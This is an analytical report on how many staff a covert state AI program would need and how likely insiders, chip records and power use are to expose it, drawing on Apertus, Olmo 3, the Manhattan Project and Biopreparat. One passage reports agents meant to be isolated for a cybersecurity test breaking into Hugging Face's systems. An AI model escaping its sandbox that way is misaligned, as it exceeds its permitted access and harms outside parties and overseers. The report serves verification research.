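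The team also took much of the model's design from published research. Grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it writes an answer, came from Google researchers. For long texts, the team adapted a method from Meta's Llama 3. Researchers outside Switzerland developed the method it used to protect against the model memorizing text. That method leaves some tokens out of the error calculation, so the model never practices reproducing a whole passage.

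The team's changes to what it borrowed made training 30 to 40 percent more efficient in trials on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The team also tested the changes in a short repeat of the training of OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's previous model family. Because the institute had published its methods, the Swiss researchers could measure their changes against a known result without first building a good model for comparison.

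Public datasets, such as the FineWeb-2 collection that Apertus used, save at least as much labor. Olmo 3's release goes further than most by including the data, code, logs and saved copies of the models from every stage of training. A new team can see how the error changed during a successful run, which it might otherwise need several failed runs to learn.

Commercial models can also do some of a team's work, such as writing solutions or captions for training data. A company's terms of service may forbid customers from training a competing model on its outputs, and the Swiss team discarded post-training data whose license did not allow such use. Teams with looser rules can avoid a good deal of human writing. They can also skip the original pretraining by starting from a company's trained parameters, as Singapore and Shanghai do.

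Free training tools work best for smaller models on common chips, and leading companies keep many of their best methods secret. A team that relies on published work can follow the frontier cheaply, but it usually learns of an advance only after someone publishes it or works it out independently. To train a frontier model, a state would need either people who know the unpublished methods or enough researchers and chips to rediscover them.

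### Whether small teams make weaker models

State teams are mostly smaller than commercial ones and their models are mostly weaker, but this correlation alone does not show that small teams cause weaker models. The best evidence that they do is probably a comparison between Apertus-70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Both have 70 billion parameters and were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the usual formula estimates the same training compute for each, 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's model came out more than a year earlier, yet it is better at mathematics and code. Meta's team had hundreds of people, many of them working on post-training.

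But the two projects also had different aims. About 40 percent of the Apertus pretraining data was in languages other than English, while Meta concentrated on far fewer languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus was the strongest open pretrained model on multilingual tests. Training on 1,811 languages leaves less computing for mathematics in English, regardless of team size.

The Swiss rules on data may also have weakened the model, though perhaps not much. Dongyang Fan, one of the Apertus contributors, and several colleagues tested the effect of excluding websites that have opted out of AI training. They found almost no loss of general knowledge, but some loss in specialized fields such as biomedicine, where a few big publishers hold much of the best text.

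Olmo 3 makes it possible to separate some of these influences. The Allen Institute is not a state body and does not sell models, and its 67 authors are fewer than the 102 people credited on Apertus. With 32 billion parameters and about 5.5 trillion tokens, the larger Olmo 3 model took

6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about a sixth of what Apertus-70B took. In the results that the institute published with the model, Olmo 3 32B nevertheless beats Apertus-70B clearly on mathematics and code. Ettinger and colleagues were aiming for those abilities, along with reasoning over long texts and the use of software tools. They called the reasoning version of their model the strongest fully open one released up to that time.

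The Olmo 3 team listed fewer authors and used much less computing power than the Apertus team, but its model did better on the tasks the Olmo team had chosen. The later release date explains little of this difference, since Olmo 3 appeared only a few months after Apertus. But the institute had spent years on earlier versions and may have had more people working full time. If the first 30 authors listed for Olmo 3 are its core team, that team was nearly twice the size of the Swiss core team. It is therefore possible that a few dozen experienced full-time staff accomplish more than a hundred occasional contributors.

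Olmo 3 is an imperfect control because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also receives public money. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for the institute's work on open models for science, about half of it from the government. The institute still chooses its own staff and methods, so the comparison is still a fair test of whether a mid-sized noncommercial team can do well.

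Commercial models offer further evidence that larger teams do not always build better models. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the computing power of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to train and has fewer than half as many named contributors. It came out five months later and matched or beat Llama on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report. Motif's lead over the three surviving Korean consortia on the independent index is especially useful evidence because the teams had the same official goal and deadline, although they may have had different amounts of their own computing power.

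A team of 20 still can't run hundreds of experiments at once or prepare tasks for every profession, and it may lose a year if a key person leaves. These weaknesses matter most at the frontier, where nobody has published the method. Behind the frontier, a small team seems able to do well if it has good people, enough chips, and only a few aims.

### How far state models are from the frontier

No state program has a model at the frontier in late 2026. One engineer estimated that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best US models at its release, and the modest further training for Apertus 1.5 is unlikely to have closed the gap. The Korean project has not announced that any team has reached its goal of 95 percent of the leading models' performance. Shanghai's largest models may be the closest to the frontier for scientific work, but much of their ability comes from the original pretraining,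 which was done by companies.

The difference in computing alone would be enough to explain a large gap. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, roughly 80 times as much as Apertus-70B, and the largest runs have probably grown since. Every state-trained language model in the table used less than a seventieth of Grok 4's computing. Until a state program trains a model with as much computing as the leading companies use, its results can't show whether a team of its size would be enough at the frontier.

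South Korea's planned program for 2027 might provide a better test. If its 10,000 Vera Rubin chips were as fast as Nvidia's older B200 and ran for six months at 30 percent of peak speed, they could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. They are actually several times faster than the B200 for this kind of work, so a single run might be as large as Grok 4's, about two years after xAI trained it.

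## How many people a covert state program would need

A verifier looking for a covert program wants to find anyone who knows something about it, and most of those people would never appear in a technical report. Baker and colleagues list seven kinds of people who would have information about a large amount of undeclared AI computing. They don't specify how much each group would know, so the second column below is a judgment. Fully informed staff know that the program exists and what it is for. Partly informed staff see part of the work, such as chips or power, without being told its purpose.

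| Role | What they would probably know | On public programs' lists? |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers | Mostly fully informed | Yes |
| Officials who order or coordinate the program | Fully informed | Almost never |
| People who defeat the agreement's other checks | Fully informed | No public equivalent |
| Data center builders and operators, including guards | Partly informed | Builders never, operators sometimes |
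| Suppliers of chips, power and equipment | Partly informed | Almost never |
| Designers and installers of the computing cluster | Mostly partly informed | Sometimes |
| Finance, purchasing and legal staff | Mostly partly informed | Rarely |

Even the Apertus list, which includes computing-center staff and two lawyers, leaves out builders, guards and suppliers. The top row also includes some researchers who never join the covert program. People on a permitted project might notice if managers altered it to hide a forbidden one.

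People who know only part of a covert program can still help a verifier, because what they have seen may contradict an official declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors ask employees to check the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. A technician who has installed 5,000 chips in a building that officially has none could report the discrepancy without knowing what the chips are for.

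If the agreement relied on security features in the chips, a state would need rare specialists to defeat them. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Another put the number in Europe at 200 or more. Verifiers could plausibly identify most of the leading researchers and give them a chance to report a violation.

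Suppliers are the hardest group to count. The chip maker TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each have around 100,000 employees, nearly all of whom would know nothing useful about any one customer.

A state could also misuse a data center that inspectors already know about. That would involve no new builders or suppliers, but the staff who manage or oversee the cluster might notice. The estimates below are for a hidden data center.

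### How much computing a state might hide

The number of builders, operators and suppliers depends on the program's computing power, which researchers usually measure in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the number of chips that outsiders can't trace to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI linked 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The true figure is probably far lower, since most chips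 without a known owner presumably belong to ordinary businesses.

The two researchers also consider how large a single hidden site could be. Sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, but they can't rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Smaller sites have weaker physical signs and also employ fewer people, which leaves fewer potential human sources.

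The most direct estimate of how much computing a state could hide comes from the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together. The forecasters assume that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the US enforces the deal competently. They estimate that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing (an 80 percent interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before adjusting for detection. The hidden project in the scenario is smaller, at about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of a world total of roughly 200 million in early 2029.

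The forecasters had different intuitions about covert projects and still describe their uncertainty about these numbers as substantial. But existing chip smuggling makes the estimate at least plausible. According to a reposted summary of its work, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by 2025, based on evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and evidence of their resale. Many of those chips probably went to private companies, though, and export controls are weaker than the inspections a serious agreement would bring.

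An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 10,000 of them ran for 100 days at 30 percent of that speed, they could perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about four times what Apertus-70B took. With 100,000, a program could do about half the computing that went into Grok 4. With 1.5 million, it could do nearly eight times as much as Grok 4 took, if it could use them all for one run, which would be difficult across many sites.

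A shortage of chips would therefore not rule out a training run that was very large by 2025 standards. A hidden program would still have far less computing power than an open one. Epoch AI estimated that an open US national project could gather around 27 million H100-equivalents, 18 times the median estimate for the hidden Chinese program.

More researchers could make up for only part of that gap. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would slow AI's self-accelerating progress about sixfold. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the scenario, reports that a state with 1.5 percent of the world's computing would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. That forecast rests on many guesses, but a program with few chips would have little use for thousands of researchers.

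### Low, middle and high totals for three aims

The number of staff needed also depends on what the state wants. It might want a model like Apertus, trained with free software and published methods. It might want to follow the leading companies at some distance, using methods they had published or its spies had stolen. Or it might try to advance the frontier, which would require discovering new methods itself.

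Each cell in the table below gives a low, middle and high number of people. Only the researcher row has much evidence behind it, and all the other inputs are invented for illustration.

| Role | Model like Apertus | Follower | Advancing the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 10 / 25 / 60 | 50 / 150 / 400 | 200 / 700 / 1,500 |
| Officials, including those who vet staff | 5 / 15 / 40 | 10 / 30 / 80 | 20 / 60 / 150 |
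| People who defeat other checks | 5 / 10 / 20 | 5 / 20 / 50 | 10 / 40 / 100 |
| **Fully informed** | **20 / 50 / 120** | **65 / 200 / 530** | **230 / 800 / 1,750** |
| Cluster designers and installers | 5 / 10 / 30 | 10 / 40 / 100 | 30 / 100 / 300 |
| Builders and operators | 20 / 80 / 250 | 100 / 400 / 1,200 | 400 / 1,500 / 5,000 |
| Suppliers' staff | 5 / 20 / 80 | 20 / 80 / 300 | 50 / 300 / 1,000 |
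| Finance, purchasing and legal staff | 5 / 10 / 20 | 10 / 30 / 70 | 20 / 100 / 200 |
| **Partly informed** | **35 / 120 / 380** | **140 / 550 / 1,670** | **500 / 2,000 / 6,500** |
| **Everyone** | **55 / 170 / 500** | **205 / 750 / 2,200** | **730 / 2,800 / 8,250** |

For simplicity, the table counts the people in its first three rows as fully informed and everyone else as partly informed. Some cluster designers would surely learn the program's purpose, and some researchers might not.

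For a model like Apertus, the low figure of 10 researchers is slightly more than Falcon-H1's core team, and the high figure of 60 is the top of the guess for Apertus's full-time equivalents. The follower's middle figure matches the roughly 150 research and engineering staff on DeepSeek's list, and its high figure matches the upper estimate of the labor behind Llama 3. For the frontier, the closest evidence is Baker and colleagues' count of 1,254 contributors to Google's Gemini, 712 of them core. They counted 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, so 200 would be a lean team.

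The low totals are probably too low and the high ones too high, because each is calculated with every role at the same extreme. A program might well have few researchers and many builders.

The number of fully informed staff depends most on the state's aim. The middle estimate is 16 times higher for a frontier program than for a model like Apertus. For a given aim, the number of researchers has the largest effect. For the follower, changing only that input from its low to its high value raises the fully informed total from 100 to 450, while changing only the number of officials raises it from 180 to 250.

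The number of builders and operators has the largest effect on the total headcount. Changing that input alone moves the follower's total from 450 to 1,550. Verifiers could therefore learn a good deal from better data on how many people it takes to build and run data centers of different sizes.

The table is a snapshot, and turnover like the Falcon team's would raise the number of people who knew about a program that lasted several years.

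An agreement that stopped open development could also change what the third aim requires. The frontier would stop advancing, so a covert program would only need to surpass the last permitted model rather than keep up with rivals. The program could proceed slowly with a smaller staff, though more people would join and leave over the longer period.

### The pool of capable researchers

Whether a state could find 700 suitable researchers depends on how many exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of relevant experts at hundreds to thousands. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts it at thousands to tens of thousands.

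Much of the difference probably comes from whom they count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier development. It also estimates that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences and that tens of millions may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

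A team of 25 would barely reduce any of these groups. The follower's 150 researchers would be 3 percent of the 5,000 technical staff at the top companies, and the frontier program's 700 would be 14 percent. No single country could draw on all 5,000. If a country had a third of them, a program of 700 would take more than two-fifths of that third, and colleagues at home and abroad would probably notice that so many people had stopped publishing or changed jobs.

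The state could instead train new people or recruit from universities. But frontier experience is scarce, and the few hundred critical researchers would be the easiest for other governments to watch. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include monitoring where AI researchers work. Such monitoring would do little against a team like the one behind Apertus but might be quite effective against a frontier program.

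Some frontier research needs few chips. Scher cites a study that found about half of the new algorithms used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. But many ideas that work in small trials fail in large ones, so a program using such discoveries would still need a large cluster and the people to run it.

### How far the public evidence carries over

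A covert program could be smaller than a public one that trained the same model. It could do without customer support, publications and coverage of most languages, and replace part-time staff with fewer full-time staff.

A government could also staff the program with people who already have the right experience. A state with strong AI companies could draft their employees, and one with nuclear weapons laboratories could use scientists there who already hold security clearances. Like the employees who train South Korea's national models, drafted employees might never appear on a government payroll.

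Secrecy would require other staff to vet recruits, guard buildings and keep the program's computers separate from other networks. If the program relied on stolen methods, the intelligence officers who stole them would also know something about it.

Losing outside help might add more to a covert program's staff than the extra security would. Public programs relied on chip makers and cloud companies to keep their hardware working. A covert program would have to employ its own hardware specialists, accept slower repairs or tell a supplier's engineers enough for them to help. It could still use free software and published research.

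It is unclear which of these effects is larger. For a model like Apertus, the savings probably outweigh the additions, since so much of the public team's work served openness and language coverage. The public evidence is also strongest for this kind of model, because state institutes and universities have trained comparable ones. The follower's figures depend on lists published by companies, whose staff had their suppliers' full support. There is very little evidence for the frontier, because public state programs trail the leading companies, and those companies no longer publish enough to show how many people a new advance takes.

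### Compartmentalization and the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of a government keeping a huge technical program secret. At its peak in June 1944, it employed nearly 129,000 people, including about 84,500 construction workers and 40,500 plant operators. *Life* magazine estimated in 1945 that before the bombs fell, no more than a few dozen people had understood the whole project and perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms.

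That estimate was a journalist's guess and is probably too low. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, the physicist Robert Serber began an introductory course in April 1943 by telling new arrivals that the goal was to build one. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted them to discuss problems across divisions because he thought this would speed up the design. At Oak Ridge, by contrast, the young women who adjusted dials on machines that separated uranium did not know what the machines were for.

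Even the Manhattan Project kept its core scientists informed. Its fully informed share was small because 97 percent of its workers were building or running plants. In the middle estimate for a frontier AI program, builders and operators make up only about 54 percent of the 2,800 people. If just 1 percent of those people were fully informed, as *Life*'s figures would suggest, that would be 28 people, fewer than the officials alone.

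Some AI work can be split into small, separate tasks. People can convert documents to text or write mathematics problems without knowing which model will be trained on the results. Most contributors to the first Apertus already seem to have had fairly narrow jobs.

Hiding the program's purpose from the people closest to the training run would be harder. Engineers who operate the run can see how many chips it uses and how large the model is, and testers can see what the model can do. Faults also span more than one job, as the researchers and engineers on Alps found. The Apertus team had to discard a training run partly because nobody had kept track of all the data, and dividing the work more strictly would probably make such mistakes more common.

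AI workers would also guess the purpose of their work more easily. Few plant operators in 1944 had reason to suspect an atomic bomb, but after a well-publicized agreement on AI, an engineer who saw thousands of AI chips in an unmarked building would have a fairly good idea of what they might be for.

The estimate of fully informed staff is quite uncertain because an engineer might still believe that the state had declared the site or that the work was permitted. If only one in five of the follower's researchers knew that the program was secret and forbidden, the middle estimate would fall from 200 to 80.

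Scher points out that AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programs because only the chips and data centers leave much of a physical trace. A covert AI program would therefore probably have far fewer people than the Manhattan Project, but a much larger share of them would know what they were working on.

### AI agents as a substitute for staff

All these figures assume that people do most of the research, which is becoming less true. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

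This doesn't mean that OpenAI could do without 46 percent of its researchers, because employees choose which tasks to hand over and somebody has to find and repair the failures. The agents also did best in work that already needs very few people, since two or three can watch a pretraining run. Still, the success rate doubled in seven months, so staffing estimates based on models from 2024 or 2025 are already somewhat out of date.

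In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

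Progress at twice the speed does not show that half the staff could maintain the old speed. Anthropic used AI while adding both people and computing power, and its headcount more than quintupled between the end of 2024 and September 2026. A program with a fixed number of chips might not get the same benefit.

Work that AI can't yet do also limits how much a program can reduce its staff. Kwa, a METR researcher, has modeled this for Anthropic, though some colleagues disagree with the result. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and the other half on work that nothing can replace, such as choosing and interpreting experiments. Even if AI made coding instant, each researcher could do at most twice as much, so the program would still need at least half as many researchers to do the same work.

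If AI agents replaced half the researchers in the middle frontier case, the number of researchers would fall from 700 to 350 and the number of fully informed staff from 800 to 450. The total would fall only from 2,800 to 2,450, because agents can't pour concrete, guard a building or replace a broken chip. Baker and colleagues expect that leaders, maintenance workers and people who oversee the AI systems would remain even if AI engineers could do all the technical work. The cuts would therefore mostly affect the people who know the most about the program, leaving fewer of them for a verifier to rely on.

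Agents also use computing power. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, 350 researchers would use $840,000 a day. A covert program would have to run most of these agents on its own hidden chips, because sending research questions to a foreign company would reveal its work. It would also need a capable model to start with. The AI Futures Project still considers it an open question whether companies can prevent the theft of trained models.

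As AI agents improve, verifiers may have to pay more attention to the AI systems themselves. Scher notes that AI systems used as researchers are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, but that monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people closely. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems used as engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A state could undo that training, but the people who did so would know about the violation.

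Agents can also attract attention by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR found that about 700 agents took part. A covert program with few human staff would have fewer people to notice such behavior in time, and a break-in at a foreign company could reveal the program even if every employee kept it secret.

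## From the number of people to the chance of exposure

A simple formula connects the number of people who know about a covert program with its chance of exposure. Suppose that each of them exposes the program with probability q in any year, independently of the others. One person then stays silent for a year with probability 1 − q. The program stays secret only if all N people stay silent in each of t years, which means multiplying 1 − q by itself N × t times. So

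chance of exposure within t years = 1 − (1 − q)^(N × t).

Over five years, a rate of four in a million and a rate of one in a thousand lead to very different results:

| People who know | q = 0.000004 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 percent | 39 percent |
| 500 | 1 percent | 92 percent |
| 5,000 | 10 percent | nearly 100 percent |

Uncertainty about q matters more than uncertainty about team size. For a program that follows the leading companies, the estimates of fully informed staff ranged from 65 to 530, a factor of eight, while the low and high rates for q differ by a factor of 250. With the middle estimate of 200 people, the chance of exposure within five years is 0.4 percent at the low rate and 63 percent at the high one. The chance would reach 50 percent after about 870 years at the low rate and three and a half years at the high rate.

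Team size still matters if q is high. If q is one in a thousand, going from 65 people to 530 raises the five-year chance of exposure from 28 to 93 percent. If q is four in a million, the chance stays at about 1 percent or less, so a verifier would learn very little from a better head count.

Strictly, N × t should be the total number of years that people spend knowing the secret, including people who have left the program. If a program of 200 replaces 40 people a year, 360 people know the secret in the fifth year. The total over five years is then 1,400 person-years instead of 1,000, and the chance of exposure at the high rate rises from 63 to 75 percent. If each of the follower's 550 partly informed staff is also a tenth as likely to expose the secret as a fully informed colleague, together they add as much risk as 55 more insiders.

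### Where the low rate comes from

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon have come to light. To do this, Grimes estimated a leak rate from three real scandals. For each, Grimes took the number of people involved and the years until exposure, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by then, and solved for the rate.

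| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| Unreliable forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

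Grimes's equation differs slightly from the one above because it caps expected leaks at one a year, however large the group. For 500 people at the high rate, it gives an 86 percent chance of exposure instead of 92 percent. At low rates, the two equations give almost identical results.

Grimes deliberately counted too many people, which lowers the estimated chance that any one of them exposes the secret. The 30,000 people counted for PRISM are the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. The FBI figure of 500 covers the whole forensic staff, although only 28 examiners worked on the hair analysis at the center of the scandal. With 28 people, the same method gives a rate of about 0.004, a thousand times the lowest estimate. The rate of one in a thousand is only an illustration, but it falls well within this range.

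The original paper also contained a mathematical error. For groups that shrink as members die, its curves showed the chance of past exposure falling over time, which is impossible. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader's comment on the journal's website, pointed this out within days. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) then replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over time as the group changes. The results for groups of constant size, including the three rates, did not change.

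Other objections are harder to answer. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that all three conspiracies were exposed. Nobody can count the ones that are still secret, so the sample probably overstates the chance of exposure. Grimes's inflated head counts bias the estimate the other way, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger. The cases also have little in common, and the Tuskegee researchers even published their results in medical journals.

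Three cases are a small sample, and one of the rates is about 60 times the other two. Later work has not added to the evidence. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the lowest rate from 2016 to new examples and did not estimate a new one.

Hagen also disputes the assumption that a single leak is enough. Before Edward Snowden used documents to expose the NSA's surveillance in 2013, an AT&T technician and two NSA employees had revealed parts of it, with little effect. For a covert AI program, q should therefore be the chance that somebody provides evidence that other governments believe. If they believe only one leak in five, q is a fifth of the leak rate.

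The formula also assumes that people act independently, although colleagues share managers, guards and fears. Suppose a program is equally likely to be very disciplined, with q at four in a million, or lax, with q at one in a thousand. For 500 people over five years, the chance of exposure is the average of 1 and 92 percent, or about 46 percent. Putting the average rate into the formula would give 71 percent. Treating an uncertain rate as known therefore makes a covert program look easier to catch than it is.

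### Biopreparat

The Soviet organization Biopreparat is a closer parallel to a covert AI program because it broke an arms control agreement. It developed biological weapons under the cover of civilian biotechnology, although the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention that bans them. Ken Alibek, once its second-in-command, told the US Congress that it had about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities and made up over half of the Soviet biological weapons program (Alibek (1999), in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*).

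The Soviet government set up Biopreparat in 1974. It stayed largely hidden for about 15 years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and became the first insider to describe it to the West.

If all 32,000 employees had known the secret the whole time, the formula would give an 85 percent chance of exposure at the low rate. At the high rate, about 32 people a year would have exposed the program, so it would have been unlikely to last even a few months.

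But most employees were not supposed to know. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes extreme compartmentalization, with a special "F clearance" for people who needed access to the program. At the Vector institute, only 30 of the 4,200 staff had it. The same share of all 32,000 employees would be about 230 people. Over 15 years, their chance of exposing the program would be 1.4 percent at the low rate and 97 percent at the high one.

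Grimes's method gives a rate of 0.0000014 if everyone knew and 0.0002 if only those 230 did, a difference of a factor of 140 from the same history. The true number of people who knew was probably somewhere in between. Staff without the clearance were told that their institutes did civilian research or worked on defenses against biological attack, but many must have guessed more. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the program, later scoffed that only a child could have missed its purpose. According to Zilinskas, military scientists also let details slip to civilian colleagues while working or relaxing together.

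Western governments had reason to be suspicious before Pasechnik defected. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Pasechnik later described a network of secret laboratories that posed as a commercial organization (Wright 2001, *Vladimir Pasechnik*). According to the Federation of American Scientists, the program was ten times as large as British or US intelligence had estimated.

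Even Pasechnik's defection did not stop the program quickly. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately in May 1990, and Soviet officials denied everything. Foreign inspectors first visited in 1991, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992. Alibek defected that year and supplied more detail. A covert AI program could finish a large training run in far less time than the period between Pasechnik's defection and Yeltsin's admission.

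### An informant in Taiwan's nuclear program

Taiwan had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but worked secretly toward a nuclear weapon. Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the institute at the center of this work, was a CIA informant. In January 1988 the CIA brought Chang and his family to the United States. The US government then pressed Taiwan to end the program and shut down its largest research reactor, and Taiwan soon did both.

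Taiwan depended on the United States for its security, which gave Washington a kind of leverage it did not have over Moscow. The case also shows that q depends partly on how hard other governments try to recruit employees and help them leave, so it should not be treated as a fixed property of employees. An intelligence service had recruited Chang and could offer him a way out. Chang's own views also mattered. He later said the 1986 Chernobyl accident had helped convince him that stopping the weapons program was right.

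### Whether state employees are less likely to talk

*Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving. A state can do far more than a company to deter people from leaving. It can vet recruits, watch them, take away their passports, imprison them for talking, and threaten their families. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator might confine the work to a small group it had vetted and kept under surveillance.

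Loyalty can keep people quiet without threats. In briefings, the KGB, the Soviet security service, told Biopreparat's scientists that the United States had a similar program, so their own work seemed like national defense. Some scientists later said nobody had told them about the Biological Weapons Convention. People who believe their work is legal, or that the other side is cheating too, have less reason to report it.

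Fear of the technology could raise q. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. Weapons scientists can hope that nobody will use the weapon, but AI researchers who expect to lose control of the system may see the project itself as a danger to everyone, including their own children. Managers would presumably try not to hire people with such fears, but some employees might develop them as the models improved.

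Private companies pay well for AI skills, so their job offers might also draw people away. But there seems to be no good evidence on how often such offers lead state AI staff to reveal secrets, and a researcher can change jobs without revealing any. An agreement that stopped frontier research would also leave fewer companies hiring for it.

q is probably lower for a closed state's carefully chosen staff than for employees of an open institution. The Soviet case suggests that such a state still couldn't count on secrecy for decades. An AI program might need only a few years, and the evidence is too thin to say whether exposure is likely in that time.

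### Rewards, asylum and the problem of closed states

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would protect whistleblowers, partly because insiders may be afraid of what they are building. Scher proposes secure and sometimes anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, large rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

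The model for the rewards is a program at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But other governments could hardly collect a fine from a state that denied having a covert program, so they would probably have to pay the reward themselves. Money can also attract false reports, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after independent confirmation.

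Scher also wants national leaders to announce that taking part in a secret project is a serious offense, even if a superior orders it. This would make it harder to keep staff ignorant of the agreement, as Biopreparat's scientists said they had been. A government that planned to cheat could still make the announcement and privately tell its staff to ignore it.

Whistleblowers can't easily stay anonymous if only a few employees ever meet an inspector. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that all relevant employees make regular visits of equal length, so that a whistleblower's visit looks like any other. This requires the inspected state to cooperate, and it would not send people from an undeclared site. Inspectors could compare the list of employees with publications and social media to look for missing names. They could also question the employees who did come, any of whom might reveal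 that the list was false.

Scher and Thiergart call for reporting channels that would work even under intense state surveillance. They rate whistleblower programs as highly feasible and think states could set them up in less than a year. Reaching the people who need them would be much harder. An engineer in a guarded compound may have no private telephone, no chance to travel, and relatives whom the state can punish. Baker and colleagues doubt that incentives would overcome a determined effort to divide up information and keep staff loyal.

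Foreign travel offers one way around this. Pasechnik defected during a trip to France. A state could forbid its AI staff to travel, but if well-known researchers suddenly stopped going abroad, their foreign colleagues might notice.

### Signs that need no informant

Some signs of a covert program, such as missing chips, don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk. Under the draft treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Governments would find existing chips through sales records and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. A gap in the records would show that chips were missing, though not where they had gone.

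Electricity use is harder to hide at larger scales. With cooling and other equipment, an H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them would draw about 14 megawatts and 100,000 about 140. The smaller site could pass for an ordinary factory, but the larger one would need a substantial grid connection or its own power station, and would give off heat that infrared satellite images might show. A state could spread the chips over many small sites, but it would have to connect them and staff each one.

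Spending also leaves records. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring, and Baker and colleagues suggest audits to check an organization's cash flows for discrepancies. A state can forge accounts or hide the spending in a secret military budget, so these methods would probably work better against companies and foreign suppliers than against the state itself.

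Researchers can also reveal a secret program when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. An agreement that banned frontier AI research would weaken this sign, because law-abiding researchers would stop publishing too. Verifiers would have to find out where the experts now worked and whether their declared jobs made sense.

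These methods could matter most when staff almost never talk. Suppose that physical and financial signs have a 10 percent chance of exposing a program each year, whatever its staff do. This figure is invented for illustration, and it amounts to a 41 percent chance over five years. For a program of 200 people, it would raise the total chance of exposure from 0.4 to 41 percent at the low rate, and from 63 to 78 percent at the high rate.

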